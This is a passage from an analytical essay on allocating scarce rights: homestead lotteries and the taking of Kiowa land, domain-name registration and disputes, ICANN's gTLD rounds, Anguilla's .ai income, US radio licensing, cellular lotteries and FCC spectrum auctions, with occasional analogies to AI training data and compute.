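Speed gave no advantage in a lottery, but entrants still had to travel to register. With odds of about 1 in 25, a chance at a parcel worth $1,000 would justify spending up to $40 on the trip, and 25 people who each spent that much would together use up the parcel's full value. Many came by train and probably spent less than their chance was worth, and they had no reason to fight over who had arrived first. But the draw did not favour good farmers, so the use requirement was still needed to screen the winners.

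### What the government got for free land

The economist Douglas Allen argued in 1991 and 2019 that the government gave people valuable land in return for settling it, even though they wasted part of its value by hurrying. In the 1860s the government's hold on the West was weak, and the Confederacy, foreign powers and Native nations all threatened it. In Allen's account, families living on their claims helped to hold the territory, unlike investors who bought land and stayed in New York.

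These threats had passed by about 1890, yet 63 percent of the 1.27 million homesteads that Allen and Leonard trace in 16 western states date from after 1895. They argue that the danger now came from the courts. The government had taken a great deal of Native land under doubtful agreements or none, and a judge might rule against it. Once farms and towns covered the land, a government that lost in court would probably have to pay compensation rather than return the land.

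To test this, Allen and Leonard sorted the transfers of Native land into "ceded" and "taken", relying mostly on notes in an 1899 compilation. They then matched the transfers to homestead and cash-sale records from 1862 to 1940. Among plots that settlers claimed after 1895, taken land was 8.4 percentage points more likely than ceded land to go to a homesteader rather than a buyer, against a base rate of 77.9 percent. The estimate allows for soil, terrain and distance to streams and railways.

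Their own account of prices offers an explanation that depends less on intent. A doubtful title makes land cheaper, and land worth less than $1.25 an acre would have gone to homesteaders whatever the government intended. The government's sales of former reservation land are better evidence of intent, because even paying buyers had to live there. But Congress also disliked speculators, so the residence rule may have had more than one purpose.

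### The land already had owners

The land was "public" because the United States had acquired it from Native nations, sometimes by treaty and sometimes by force. The General Allotment Act of 1887 then let the government divide reservations into individual plots of 80 to 320 acres for Native people, with or without the tribe's agreement, and open the remaining land to outsiders. Through this and later acts, tribes lost between 90 and 100 million acres, about two-thirds of their land.

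The 1901 lottery gave away land from one such division. A federal commission had tried to get the Kiowa to accept allotment in the early 1890s, but they refused. Allen and Leonard recount that the commissioners returned to Washington with an altered agreement and counterfeit signatures, and were still at least 21 names short. Congress approved the agreement in 1900. Lone Wolf, a Kiowa leader, sued, but the Supreme Court ruled for the government in 1903. By then the lottery winners had their claims. Settlement can still carry legal weight. In 1984 the Supreme Court acknowledged that a reservation might have shrunk "de facto, if not de jure" where settlers had flooded in.

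*The History Wars and Property Law* (Park, 2022) argues that taking possession of American land meant dispossessing somebody, and that the state left much of the enforcement and violence to settlers. Edwards, Friefeld and Wingo reply that homesteading's role in dispossession varied by place and time. They accept that homesteaders displaced Native people in the Dakota and Oklahoma territories, but see a weaker link elsewhere. Their argument concerns who displaced Native people and does not show that the land was unowned.

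Most Native people could not use the Act either, because they were not citizens and could not naturalise. Black Americans could claim land once an 1866 law confirmed their citizenship. Citizens of Asian descent could do so after a Supreme Court ruling in 1898, but most Asian immigrants could not become citizens. Settling the land was expensive even for those who qualified, since a family needed tools, a house and enough food to last until the first harvest.

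Calling a resource unowned amounts to deciding that the people already using it have no claim worth respecting. Treating the newcomers equally does not justify that decision. People wrote the online text that trains language models, so a similar objection applies to treating it as free to take. The objection is weaker in one respect, because writers still have their text after a company copies it, whereas the Kiowa lost their land.

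## First-come registration: domain names

An internet domain name such as umbro.com does not exist until somebody registers it, so the first registrant does not take it from anyone. But companies were already using many of the words as trademarks, and they had far more success than the Kiowa in getting the law to recognise their earlier claims.

### How a name comes to exist

Computers on the internet find each other by number. In 2000 the Virginia Supreme Court's website had the number 208.210.219.101, which few people would remember, so it also had a name, courts.state.va.us. Justice Kinser (2000), in *Network Solutions, Inc. v. Umbro International, Inc*, explained that each part of a name, read from right to left, picks out a more specific area. Four terms describe the system:

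- The root is the top of the hierarchy and lists every ending that works.
- A top-level domain is one of those endings, such as .com or .ai.
- A registry keeps the database of names under one ending.
- A registrar takes registrations from the public and passes them to the registry.

The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a non-profit founded in 1998, decides which new endings enter the root but does not register names itself. NIPC Law's *Introduction to Domain Name Dispute Resolution* (2015) explains that ICANN accredits registrars for general endings such as .com, while the managers of country endings set their own policies. In the mid-1990s a single company, Network Solutions, handled .com registrations under an agreement with the National Science Foundation.

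For domain names, first possession meant being the first to enter a name in Network Solutions' database. The company searched the database for an identical name and, if it found none, matched the new name to the customer's number. It did not check whether the customer had any right to the word.

Registering a domain name was free in 1994. Gary Kremen got sex.com that year by sending Network Solutions an email, as Judge Kozinski recounted in *Kremen v. Cohen* (2003). Kremen could keep the name without building a website, whereas a California miner who left a claim idle could have lost it within days.

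If the cost in the earlier worked example falls from 100 to zero, nobody loses by moving early, and the first person to arrive keeps the full 40. The waste comes later, when somebody who has a use for the name has to find the holder, bargain and perhaps sue.

### From free names to cybersquatting

Jon Postel, a computer scientist who helped run the naming system, set out its rules in a 1994 memo, *Domain Name System Structure and Delegation* (RFC 1591). He described the managers of top-level domains as trustees with a duty to serve the community, and wrote that "concerns about 'rights' and 'ownership' of domains are inappropriate." Managers had to apply the same rules to every request. If two people wanted the same name, the registry's only job was to give them contact information. Applicants had to check for themselves that they were not infringing a trademark.

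That worked while names had little value. But people often looked for a company's website by typing its name followed by .com, and only one registrant could have that address. Trademarks are less exclusive, since two companies in different trades can sometimes use the same one.

Network Solutions later began to charge, and by 2000 a new name cost $70 for the first two years and $35 a year after that. The fee gave people a reason to drop worthless names, but it hardly deterred anyone who hoped to sell a valuable one. The Canadian company that registered umbro.com had about thirty names with Network Solutions, which would have cost about $2,100 for two years at the 2000 price. One sale to a trademark owner could have covered that. Registering a name to profit from someone else's trademark is called cybersquatting.

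### How trademark holders moved ahead

Umbro, which makes football kit, sued the Canadian company in a federal court in South Carolina. The company did not appear, and in December 1997 the court barred it from using umbro.com and awarded Umbro $23,489.98 for legal fees and expenses. InternetNews' *Court Rules Domain Names Are Property* reports that the judge also turned the name over to Umbro. The Canadian company lost even though it had registered the name first. Because it lost by default, the case is weak evidence of how the court would have treated a registrant with a plausible reason for wanting the name.

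Two changes in 1999 made such challenges easier. The first was ICANN's Uniform Domain-Name Dispute-Resolution Policy (UDRP). Under the text that ICANN (1999) published, a trademark holder who wants a name must prove three things:

1. The name is identical or confusingly similar to a trademark in which the complainant has rights.
2. The registrant has no rights or legitimate interests in the name.
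3. The registrant registered the name in bad faith and is using it in bad faith.

ICANN cannot pass laws, so it imposes the policy by contract. It requires accredited registrars to have a dispute policy, and registrars require their customers to accept it. The panel that hears a complaint can only cancel the registration or transfer it to the complainant. It cannot award damages, as Mondaq explains, and either side may still go to court.

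The second change was the US Anticybersquatting Consumer Protection Act, which lets trademark owners sue for damages. It also lets them sue the name itself in the district where its registrar is located, which helps when the registrant is abroad. In such a suit, the court can only order the name forfeited, cancelled or transferred.

A trademark owner cannot take a domain name from every earlier registrant. A baker who registers her own surname for her shop could probably keep it even if a larger company has the same word as a trademark, because she has a legitimate interest in the name. If two companies hold the same trademark in different trades, the first to register the domain normally keeps it. The first-come rule survived with an added test of the registrant's motive, whereas the mining codes and the Homestead Act tested whether claimants had worked their claims.

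### Is a domain name property?

Umbro's lawyer told InternetNews that the Canadian company had no tangible assets in the United States, so to collect its money, Umbro asked a Virginia court to seize the company's other domain names and sell them to the highest bidder. It used garnishment, a procedure that lets a creditor collect what a third party owes the debtor, with Network Solutions as the third party.

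The trial court agreed, but the Virginia Supreme Court reversed in April 2000. Kinser wrote for the majority that a registrant has a contractual right to use a name for a fixed period, but that this right does not exist apart from the services that make the name work. The majority reasoned that if creditors could seize this right, they could seize practically any service, such as a prepaid satellite television channel. Two of the seven judges dissented, arguing that the customer had paid and Network Solutions had registered the names, so the right was complete and had value that creditors could seize.

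Computing time that a company has prepaid looks much like that television channel, so under the majority's reasoning, the company's creditors in Virginia would struggle to garnish it.

Kremen's case came out differently. A con man named Stephen Cohen sent Network Solutions a forged letter, and the company transferred sex.com to him without contacting Kremen. A court ordered Cohen to return the name and pay $65 million, but he fled, so Kremen sued Network Solutions. The Ninth Circuit federal appeals court held that Kremen had no contract with the company because he had paid nothing, but that he owned the name and Network Solutions could be liable for giving it away.

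The court asked whether the interest was precisely definable, whether one person could control it exclusively, and whether the supposed owner had a legitimate claim to that control. Kozinski found that domain names met all three conditions, and compared registration to "staking a claim to a plot of land at the title office".

The two decisions conflict less than they seem to. Network Solutions had conceded in the Virginia case that the right to use a domain name was a form of property, and Kinser thought it unnecessary to decide how to classify it. She was interpreting Virginia's garnishment statute, while Kozinski was applying California's law on the wrongful disposal of someone else's property. An owner may be able to sue a careless registrar over a name even if creditors can't seize it.

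The Virginia and Ninth Circuit decisions differ on where the right comes from. The Virginia court traced it to a contract for services. Kremen had no such contract, so on that reasoning it is hard to see what he could have owned. The Ninth Circuit's view seems better, because otherwise people who registered while names were free would have had little protection against a registrar's mistakes. Some later readers took the Virginia decision further than Kinser did. Techdirt's *Virginia Court Says Domain Names Are Not Property* (2014) quotes a bankruptcy ruling that cites it for the view that the debtor "lacked a property interest" in its web address.

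### Selling new endings

In 1994 Postel thought it "extremely unlikely" that new top-level domains would be created, apart from country codes. They were scarce because of policy, since whoever controls the root can add more. In 2012 ICANN invited applications for new top-level domains, at $185,000 each. It evaluated the applicants and held an auction when several wanted the same domain and could not settle the matter among themselves.

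In the best-known sale, in 2016, Nu Dot Co won .web with a bid of $135 million, using money from Verisign, which runs .com. Afilias, a losing bidder, objected that Nu Dot Co had concealed Verisign's role, and in 2021 an arbitration panel found that ICANN had broken its own bylaws in handling the complaint.

Applicants in the 2012 round could also pay each other to withdraw. Suppose someone applies for an ending they don't intend to run, and a rival pays them $1 million to withdraw. The first applicant makes $815,000 after the application fee. Such payments encourage people to file claims just to be bought out, as cheap .com registration did.

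ICANN banned these payments in the 2026 round. Applicants first go through background screening and technical, financial and operational evaluation, and some community groups can claim priority (ICANN's guide for applicants, 2026). If applicants for the same ending are still competing after that, the last resort is an auction whose proceeds go to ICANN, as Domain Incite reports. Most of the figures below come from CaptainDNS's *New gTLD 2026* (2026).

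| | 2012 round | 2026 round |
|---|---|---|
| Base fee | $185,000 | $227,000 |
| Applications | 1,930 received | 1,610 going forward in November 2026 |
| Paying a rival to withdraw | Allowed | Banned |
| New endings in the root | 1,241 by June 2026 | None yet |

Applicants could file for a domain ending at any time between 30 April and 12 August 2026, and the order in which applications arrived did not affect who would get one. Most applications came in the final days. Under a first-come rule, applicants would have rushed to file on the first morning.

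Applicants could also name a second choice, and 152 of them switched to it after seeing the competition. That left 709 applications competing with at least one other. Before the switches, .agent had the most applicants, with 13, including OpenAI and companies owned by Google and Meta. Trademark holders and others with standing may file objections until 16 March 2027, and ICANN has not set a date for resolving the contests.

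The fee is a much bigger obstacle than the old $70. North America accounts for 864 of the 1,610 applications, Africa for 16, and Latin America and the Caribbean for 11. ICANN offered qualifying applicants a discount of 75 to 85 percent, and 50 of the remaining applications come from that programme.

### Anguilla's windfall

Postel did not want to decide which places were countries, so the naming system took its two-letter country codes from an existing international list. Anguilla, a small British territory in the Caribbean, had the code AI, so .ai entered the root in 1995 for reasons unrelated to artificial intelligence.

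Anguilla earned EC$104.25 million from .ai registrations in 2024 (The Peoples Tribune's *Anguilla's .ai country code domain has now crossed one million registrations*). In 2025, the latest full year, it earned EC$230 million, or about US$85 million (Anguilla Focus' *.ai domain surge brings EC$230m windfall to Anguilla in 2025*). The government ran a surplus of EC$171 million that year, according to the region's central bank (ECCB, 2026). Without the .ai income, the same spending would have left a deficit of about EC$59 million.

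Income has grown again in 2026. Raw Story's *New numbers from tiny Caribbean island* (2026) gives EC$244 million "over the year through August", which could mean eight months or twelve. This is about 91 percent of the annual forecast, which implies a forecast of roughly EC$268 million. That is 45 percent of the EC$595.9 million in recurrent revenue that the Government of Anguilla (2026) budgeted.

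Most of this is rent, because Anguilla did not create the demand and an outside company runs the registry for what a former premier called a small percentage of the registration fees. Postel described the manager of a country code as a trustee for both the nation and the global internet community, but he set no rule about who should keep the money. He also wrote that the authority in charge of the root would generally replace a manager only if the contending parties agreed or the manager had seriously misbehaved. Anguilla's hold on .ai is therefore fairly secure, although Postel rejected the language of ownership in the same memo.

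Early registrants have gained as well. TechRadar's *The $535,000 TLD* reported in August 2026 that .ai names had reached an average value of $535,000, with sales totaling $37.7 million. If both figures cover the same sales, there were about 70 of them, so the average reflects the top of the market. The name's holder receives the resale price, and Anguilla collects the registration and renewal fees.

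Demand for .ai also depends on what people call the technology. After President Trump began promoting the name "super intelligence" in September 2026, registrations under Slovenia's .si rose from 2,000 in August to 44,000 in September. Anguilla's technology minister said .ai sales had also risen that month and thought part of the increase was probably speculation.

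## Licences awarded in the public interest: radio before auctions

Network Solutions gave a domain name to whoever asked first, without asking what they wanted it for. From 1927 the United States did nearly the opposite with radio channels. A government commission compared the applicants for a channel and licensed the one it thought would best serve the public. The licence was free, but the commission refused to give anyone ownership of a channel.

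Radio signals, unlike domain names, can overlap. A receiver picks out one frequency from the waves that reach its aerial. If two nearby stations transmit on or close to that frequency, the receiver picks up both, and the listener may be unable to follow either. Krishnamurthy, Murtazashvili and Weiss, in *On the Coexistence of Disparate Spectrum Users*, explain that the harm begins once the unwanted signal passes a certain strength at the receiver. A right to broadcast therefore needs to limit how close a rival station may be in frequency and distance, how much power it may use and at what hours it may transmit.

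### From use to licence

The Radio Act of 1912 required stations to get a licence from the Commerce Department. Congress wrote it for point-to-point messages, such as those between ships, and officials stretched it to cover broadcasting when that began around 1920. In practice they protected whoever was already using a channel. A 1923 court ruling held that Commerce Secretary Herbert Hoover could not refuse a licence, but he went on assigning wavelengths and hours.

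Then a Chicago station, WJAZ, moved to a different wavelength without permission, ignoring an informal agreement with Canada. The government sued, but in 1926 the court held that the department had no authority to assign wavelengths or hours either. Radio Broadcast, a magazine of the time, blamed WJAZ "almost singlehanded" for the resulting confusion. Hoover did not appeal. In July he announced that he would stop enforcing the existing assignments, and for seven months stations could choose their own wavelengths.

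Some broadcasters turned to the state courts. The Chicago Tribune's station, WGN, had used a wavelength of 302.8 metres, or about 990 kilocycles per second, since December 1925. Moultry, in *Tribune Co. v. Oak Leaves Broadcasting Station, Inc*, puts its audience at more than 500,000 listeners. In September 1926 a rival moved to within 50 kilocycles of WGN's frequency. The Tribune argued that it had used the wavelength first, had spent money on the station, and had taught the public where to find it. The judge ordered the rival to stay at least 50 kilocycles away, so WGN's use of one frequency had in effect won it a band 100 kilocycles wide in its area.

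Congress moved quickly to stop such rights from spreading. A joint resolution in December 1926 rejected private claims to own wavelengths, and the Radio Act of February 1927 put a licensing system in place:

- A new Federal Radio Commission issued licences for up to three years and set each station's frequency, power and hours.
- It granted a licence only where this served the "public interest, convenience, or necessity".
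- Applicants had to waive any claim to the frequency as against the government.
- Applicants whom the commission turned down could appeal to a federal court in Washington.

In 1934 Congress replaced the commission with the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) and kept the rules.

### Why Congress refused private title

The economist Ronald Coase proposed selling channels in 1959. He thought Congress was wrong to conclude from the scarcity of frequencies that the government had to hand them out, since land and steel are also scarce and people buy them.

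Hazlett (1998), in *Assigning Property Rights to Radio Spectrum Users*, argues that Congress understood what the 1927 Act would do. Under a first-user rule, newcomers could have claimed unoccupied bands and competed with the established stations, and politicians would have had little say over any station. The Act instead let established stations keep their channels for free while the commission limited entry, and it gave Congress influence over a new means of reaching voters.

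Hazlett has good evidence that lawmakers understood that private ownership was an alternative. Senator Clarence Dill, who wrote the Act, said later that Congress had meant from the start to "prevent private ownership of wave lengths". Dill also recorded that commercial broadcasters were the first to suggest the public-interest test. Hoover wrote in his memoirs that one obstacle to legislation had been "the very success of the voluntary system" (quoted by the Hoover Institution). Hazlett interprets Hoover's failure to appeal in 1926 as a way of manufacturing a crisis. This is harder to establish, because Hoover had by then lost twice in court and may have expected to lose again.

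The disorder was real. In a 1943 decision, the Supreme Court said that almost 200 new stations went on the air during the seven months, and it compared radio regulation to traffic control. Beraja and Yuchtman describe colliding signals from the early 1920s onward. But the Federal Radio Commission looked back on 1921 to 1926 as "five years of orderly development", as Reason (2024) notes, and the worst of the confusion came after Hoover stopped protecting existing users. This timing is a good argument for having somebody enforce the borders between stations, which Hazlett distinguishes from choosing who broadcasts.

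It is uncertain whether the courts could have enforced first-user rights, because the Tribune's victory came from one trial court in one state and radio waves cross state lines. The 50-kilocycle gap would also have left too few wavelengths for Chicago's stations. Broadcast channels were 10 kilocycles apart, so the 89 wavelengths covered roughly 900 kilocycles. With 50 kilocycles between stations, that was enough for about 18 full-time stations in one city, and the Chicago area had more than 40. A strict first-user rule would have forced most of the later stations to buy an earlier one, share its hours or close. Hazlett could answer that they would have bargained, as stations already did, and that the commission shut out weaker stations too.

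Moss and Fein (2003), in *Radio Regulation Revisited*, accept that Congress knowingly rejected property rights but think it had a respectable reason. Lawmakers feared that a few companies would control what Americans could hear. In January 1926, months before the breakdown, Senator James Couzens asked a Commerce Department official whether one company could take over Chicago by buying up its stations. The official replied that there was no sign of this yet. Couzens still said that Congress should not create "a franchise value for the privilege to broadcast". Representative Luther Johnson argued that if a trust bought every newspaper in the country, rivals could start new ones, but nobody could start a new station once the channels had run out.

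The Act also barred foreigners from holding licences. Moss and Fein argue that established stations had no reason to want this, since it reduced the number of potential buyers for their stations. But it also kept out foreign competitors, so it fits Hazlett's account better than they suggest.

Congress could have dealt with concentration by limiting how many channels one owner might hold and then letting people own them, which is a difficulty for Moss and Fein. They reply that the public-interest test let the commission act earlier and against more kinds of conduct than antitrust law did, but concede that lawmakers never fully explained why antitrust law would not be enough. The commission then favoured commercial broadcasters over stations with a religious or political cause, and three networks came to dominate. Congress re-enacted the 1927 Act in 1934, after seeing seven years of this system,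 and Hazlett treats that decision as evidence of what Congress had wanted.

Both accounts seem partly right. The hearings of 1924 and 1926 are full of worry about monopoly, and some of it was probably sincere. Hazlett's theory better explains why the channels stayed free of charge for decades after the results were clear.

### Free channels and control of speech

Giving licences away for free also gave the government a power over broadcasters that it did not have over newspapers. The First Amendment stops officials from telling a newspaper what to print. In 1969 the Supreme Court allowed the FCC more control over broadcasters, because far more people wanted licences than there were frequencies. Hazlett points out that charging nothing for licences helps to create that excess demand. In 1974, when the buyer of a classical music station planned to switch to contemporary music, a federal appeals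 court held that preserving a threatened format was generally in the public interest, because the channels belonged to the people and the licensees paid nothing for them.

A broadcaster with a valuable free licence and a renewal coming up will try not to annoy the people who decide on it. Hazlett compares the arrangement to a brewer that cannot watch how its wholesalers store the beer, so it pays them more than it has to, which gives them something to lose if they are caught mishandling it. In 1987 Representative John Dingell, whose committee oversaw the FCC, warned that he might make broadcasters pay for their spectrum if they escaped the rule requiring fair coverage of public issues. AI developers who relied on free, renewable grants of public compute would be exposed to similar pressure.

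The public got less in return for the licences than it was promised. The economist Harvey Levin estimated that about 80 percent of the main television stations' profits came from holding the licence, and he found that FCC policy did more to raise profits than to encourage diverse or worthwhile programmes.

### Comparative hearings

When several applicants wanted the same channel, the FCC held a comparative hearing, which worked much like a trial. According to Bazelon, Beider and Moore in *Where Do We Go From Here?*, a broadcaster might have to meet certain programming standards, while a mobile telephone company might have to prove that it had the money and skill to build a network quickly. An administrative law judge heard the case, and a review board or the full commission could look at it again.

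The commission often could not agree on which qualities should count, or how much. Once several applicants had met the standard, the standard did not help the commission choose between them. Hearings took 720 days on average, according to the FCC. During that time applicants paid lawyers and engineers to make their case look stronger than their rivals', and some lobbied. Nobody seems to have calculated what the hearings cost in total. Kwerel and Williams, in *Moving toward a Market for Spectrum*, cite an estimate that regulatory delay in introducing cellular telephones cost the American economy more than $86 billion, but this covers the whole delay, not just the hearings.

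Repeated attempts to charge for licences failed. The House passed a fee bill in 1932, but it never became law. The FCC imposed fees on its own initiative in the 1970s, and the courts made it refund them.

### The cellular lotteries

By the early 1980s the FCC had to award two cellular licences in each of 734 local markets, with one licence in each market set aside for a local telephone company. It held hearings for the 30 largest markets. Congress had refused its request to hold auctions but allowed lotteries, and the FCC awarded the other 1,408 licences by lottery between 1984 and 1989.

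Each citizen could enter once per market. Entrants were supposed to show that they could build and run a telephone system, so firms known as application mills sold them standard engineering plans and financial papers. The FCC charged no application fee until 1987. It received nearly 400,000 applications, about 284 for every licence, and the shelves broke at its processing centre in Gettysburg.

Hazlett estimates that people spent between $500 million and $1 billion on these applications, which is $1,250 to $2,500 per application. He estimates that the Treasury lost several times as much in revenue. The lotteries therefore wasted part of the rent, but most of it went to the winners.

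The best-known winner was a small partnership, usually described as a group of dentists, that drew the licence for Cape Cod in 1989. It soon sold the licence to Southwestern Bell, a large telephone company, for about $41 million, though the partners had not built a network or discovered a frequency. Bazelon and colleagues confirm that lucky applicants made windfalls in the tens of millions of dollars.

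Customers did not share in the gain. Kwerel and Strack (2001), in *Auctioning Spectrum Rights*, report that operators with free licences charged no less than operators in the same market who had bought theirs. This makes sense because a company sets its prices by what customers will pay and what competitors charge, regardless of what it paid for its licence.

Resale moved licences towards companies that could use them. Kwerel and Williams argue that where resale is easy, hearings, lotteries and auctions all lead to much the same owners in the end. But the FCC took more than six years from deciding to use lotteries to holding the last one.

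### What a licence gives and withholds

| | Owner of a piece of land | Holder of a broadcasting licence |
|---|---|---|
| How long | Indefinitely | Up to three years under the 1927 Act, then renewal |
| Permitted use | Anything lawful | One service, on a set frequency and at a set power |
| Keeping others out | Can sue trespassers | Relies mainly on the regulator |
| Sale | Free to sell | Needs approval, which officials usually gave |
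| If the government wants it back | Just compensation | Has waived any claim to the frequency |
| Rent | Keeps it, subject to tax | Keeps it, subject to tax |

A television station's licence did not let it switch to mobile telephone service, even if the switch would cause no interference. Kwerel and Williams estimated that letting one Los Angeles station switch would have been worth more than $1 billion to society. Some later licences let the holder choose the service, which brings them closer to ownership.

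The short licence term mattered less than it appears to, because the FCC nearly always renewed licences. By the 1980s broadcasters expected renewal. In 1989 the National Association of Broadcasters opposed a spectrum fee, arguing that it would break a long-standing understanding that stations used the airwaves for free in return for serving the public. When Congress authorised auctions in 1993, it exempted broadcasting licences and the renewal of existing licences.

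## Auctions: selling rights to the highest bidder

Congress let the FCC auction licences in 1993, 42 years after Leo Herzel, a law student at the University of Chicago, proposed the idea in *"Public Interest" and the Market in Color Television Regulation* (1951). Hazlett recounts that the idea came from Abba Lerner's plan for market socialism, in which the state owns resources and uses prices to decide who gets them, though Coase at first assumed that Herzel had picked it up from Chicago's free-market economists. Coase developed the argument in 1959.

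### Define, sell, resell

The government first has to define what it is selling. Regulators in the 1950s tried to eliminate interference by keeping stations far apart. Coase objected that the public then loses whatever additional stations would have carried. Hazlett, Porter and Smith (2011), in *Radio Spectrum and the Disruptive Clarity of Ronald Coase*, quote his alternative: "The aim should be to maximize output."

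An auction gives the right to whoever pays most, and the terms of the licence need not change. Coase expected auctions to find better users than hearings did. The FCC could not measure in money what each use was worth, and it could not know as much about possible uses as the businesses that might adopt them. A hearing between two broadcasters would never consider a taxi service, for example. In a passage reprinted in the Fraser Institute's *Applied Transaction Cost Economics* (2023), Coase listed a taxi service among the candidates for a frequency, along with the police, an oil company and a film studio keeping in touch with its stars.

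Finally, buyers must be free to trade and adjust their rights. Suppose one station would gain 30 a year by raising its power, but the interference would cost a neighbouring station 20 a year in lost audience. If the neighbour has a right to a clear signal, the first station can pay it 25 a year to accept the interference, leaving each station 5 better off. If the gain were only 10, they would make no deal and the power would stay low, which is the better result because the neighbour would lose more than the first station gained.

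Coase considered selling licences a limited reform without this last step, because the FCC's detailed rules left buyers little to decide. The United States has only partly taken that step. When Hazlett and his co-authors wrote, licences that let the holder choose the service covered no more than about 12 percent of the most valuable frequencies.

### The objections

Coase presented his proposal to the FCC in 1959, and the first question from a commissioner was "is this all a big joke?" The Rand Corporation, a research institute, commissioned a detailed plan from him and two other economists in 1962, then withheld it until 1995 because it feared the political reaction.

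Communications specialists argued that frequencies could not be sold because nobody could define them. Radio waves spread unpredictably, and their reach can change with the season and the time of day. More recently, the critics Dale Hatfield and Phil Weiser have counted as many as seven dimensions to a frequency, compared with two or three for land. Hazlett and colleagues reply that the waves spread in the same way under a regulator. The FCC dealt with this by leaving wide gaps between stations, and about 83 percent of local television channels were empty even after analogue broadcasting ended. Their reply is a good answer to anyone who thinks regulation avoids the problem. It does not show that private owners could settle every dispute over interference cheaply, though mobile operators seem to have done so.

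Others feared that stations would drop local news and educational programmes if they had to pay for their channels. Coase answered that the government could write these duties into the licences before selling them. If a channel is worth 100 and the duty costs 15 to perform, bidders will offer up to 85, and everyone can see what the programmes cost. Bidding can also show that a duty costs too much. In 2008 the FCC raised $19 billion from former television frequencies, but licences that had to be open to all devices drew much lower bids. A national licence with obligations to the emergency services got no bid that met the reserve price.

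Coase also thought auctions would protect broadcasters from political pressure. Hazlett and colleagues recount that Lyndon Johnson, as a congressman, used friendships at the FCC to get his wife radio and television stations cheaply. In 1970 an aide to President Nixon visited the networks and reported that they were "very much afraid of us". Such influence helps explain why the congressional committees that oversaw the FCC blocked auctions, even though the budget committees wanted the money.

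In 1987 Senator Warren Rudman objected that auctions would "aid monopolies". He had a point, because a company may bid for a licence just to keep it from a rival. Suppose a company alone in its market earns 100, while two competitors would earn 30 each. A newcomer will pay up to 30 for a second licence, but the existing company will pay up to 70 to keep its monopoly, which would leave customers worse off. Governments can respond by capping what one company may hold, reserving licences for newcomers or discounting small firms' bids. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the FCC chose discounts of 15 and 25 percent for small businesses and 15 percent for rural providers in its next large sale, and rejected a separate rural auction.

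Since the 1990s some legal scholars, among them Yochai Benkler, have argued that frequencies no longer need owners, because smart devices can share them as Wi-Fi equipment does. Hazlett and colleagues answer that if this were true, phone companies would have stopped paying billions for exclusive licences. But those payments show only what exclusive use is worth to phone companies. Wi-Fi users don't bid, so auction prices don't measure the value of a shared band. Regulators have allowed both exclusive and shared use, and *Spectrum supercycle* (Blackman, 2026) describes British plans to divide one band between mobile and Wi-Fi.

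### Bidding on everything at once

A mobile operator usually wants licences in many areas. If the government sells them one at a time, a bidder for the first has to guess what the others will cost. The economists Paul Milgrom, Robert Wilson and Preston McAfee proposed selling them all together over many rounds, in what economists call a simultaneous multiple-round auction:

1. Deposit: the FCC assigns each licence a number of bidding units, based roughly on its bandwidth and the population it covers. A bidder's deposit determines how many units it may bid on at once.
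2. Bidding: in each round, bidders may raise the price of any licence by at least a set minimum. They bid without seeing what others are doing in that round.
3. Results: the FCC posts the highest bid on every licence, so bidders can change their plans.
4. Activity: a bidder must be active on a required share of its units, either by holding the highest bid or by making a new one. Otherwise it loses some of its right to bid.
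5. Close: every licence stays open until a round passes with no new bids on any of them. The winners then pay what they bid.

The activity rule stops bidders from waiting until the end while others reveal what the licences are worth. Suppose a bidder has paid for the right to bid on up to 30 units, and the rule requires activity on two-thirds of them. If it bids on 20, its limit stays at 30. If it bids on only 10, its limit falls to 15, since 10 is two-thirds of 15, and it can't raise the limit again. In early sales the required share rose as the auction went on. Bidders also had a few waivers in case of mistakes.

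Bidders soon found ways to signal to each other. A company could offer $36,000,326 to hint that it wanted licence number 326. It could also punish a rival by bidding up the price of a licence the rival wanted. The FCC responded by making bidders choose from a list of amounts, and in 2008 it began to hide their identities during the sale.

### The exposure problem

Bidders benefit from seeing prices rise together, but a bidder can still win only half of what it needs. Suppose a company values licences A and B at 100 together but at only 20 each alone, because its network must cover both areas. One rival will pay up to 45 for A, and another will pay up to 60 for B.

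The company has to bid more than 20 on each licence to have any chance of getting the pair. Both prices climb to 45, where the rival for A drops out. The company is now committed to paying 45 for A, and at a total of 90 the pair still looks like a bargain. But the rival for B keeps going. When the price of B reaches 55, the total reaches 100, and the company has to choose (ignoring the small final increments):

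| What the company does | What it gets | What it pays | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never bids above 20 on either licence | Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Stops when the total reaches 100 | A, worth 20 | 45 | −25 |
| Keeps going until it wins B | Both, worth 100 | 105 | −5 |

Once the company is committed to buying A for 45, winning B adds 80 to the value of what it holds. Paying 60 for B therefore makes sense, even though the pair then costs 105 and is worth only 100. If its lenders won't finance more than 100 in total, the company can't pay 60 for B and ends up paying 45 for A, which is worth 20 on its own.

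A company that sees this coming may refuse to go above 20. That is the right decision here, because the rivals value the licences at 105 between them. But if the rivals would pay only 30 and 40, the licences would go to rivals who value them at 70 in total instead of the company, which values them at 100.

Package bidding lets the company bid up to 100 for A and B together, with no risk of winning only one. If its rivals value the licences at 45 and 60, it loses and pays nothing. If they value them at 30 and 40, it can win the pair for a little over 70. The drawback is that separate bidders may fail to beat a package bid even when they value the licences more in total than the package bidder does. Suppose the package bid stands at 95 and the rivals, who value the licences at 45 and 60, have bid 40 and 54. Either rival could put both ahead by raising its bid by 2, but each would prefer the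 other to pay.

The number of possible packages also grows quickly as licences are added. Ten licences can be combined into 1,023 packages, and 99 licences into about 6 × 10^29. The FCC rejected package bidding in 1994 partly for this reason. In 2008 it allowed package bids on 12 large regional licences but not on about 1,100 smaller ones, where they would have been most useful.

Prices suggest that bidders take the risk seriously. In a 2006 sale, large regional licences sold for 61 to 73 cents per megahertz per resident, while smaller ones sold for 40 to 52 cents. But SpectrumCo, a group of cable companies, assembled nearly national coverage from small licences for $2.4 billion, at least $1 billion less than two large rivals paid for comparable coverage. Hazlett and colleagues, two of whom advised SpectrumCo, still favour package bidding because they think buyers should not need expensive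 strategists to get a good price.

The FCC proposed a clock auction for its 2027 sale. This format treats similar blocks of spectrum in an area as interchangeable and raises their price until bidders want no more blocks than are for sale. A separate round of bidding then assigns exact frequencies. This saves time, but without package bids, a company that needs several areas still faces the exposure problem.

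### What the sales raised

The first American auction, in July 1994, took five days and 47 rounds. The FCC sold ten national paging licences for $617 million, but mobile phones were about to replace pagers and the licences did not prove profitable. The next large sale was of mobile phone licences. Later sales raised anything from a few hundred million to tens of billions:

| Sale | Licences | Proceeds |
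|---|---|---|
| US paging, July 1994 | 10 | $617 million |
| US mobile, December 1994 to March 1995 | 99 | $7.02 billion |
| UK third-generation (3G) mobile, spring 2000 | 5 | £22.5 billion |
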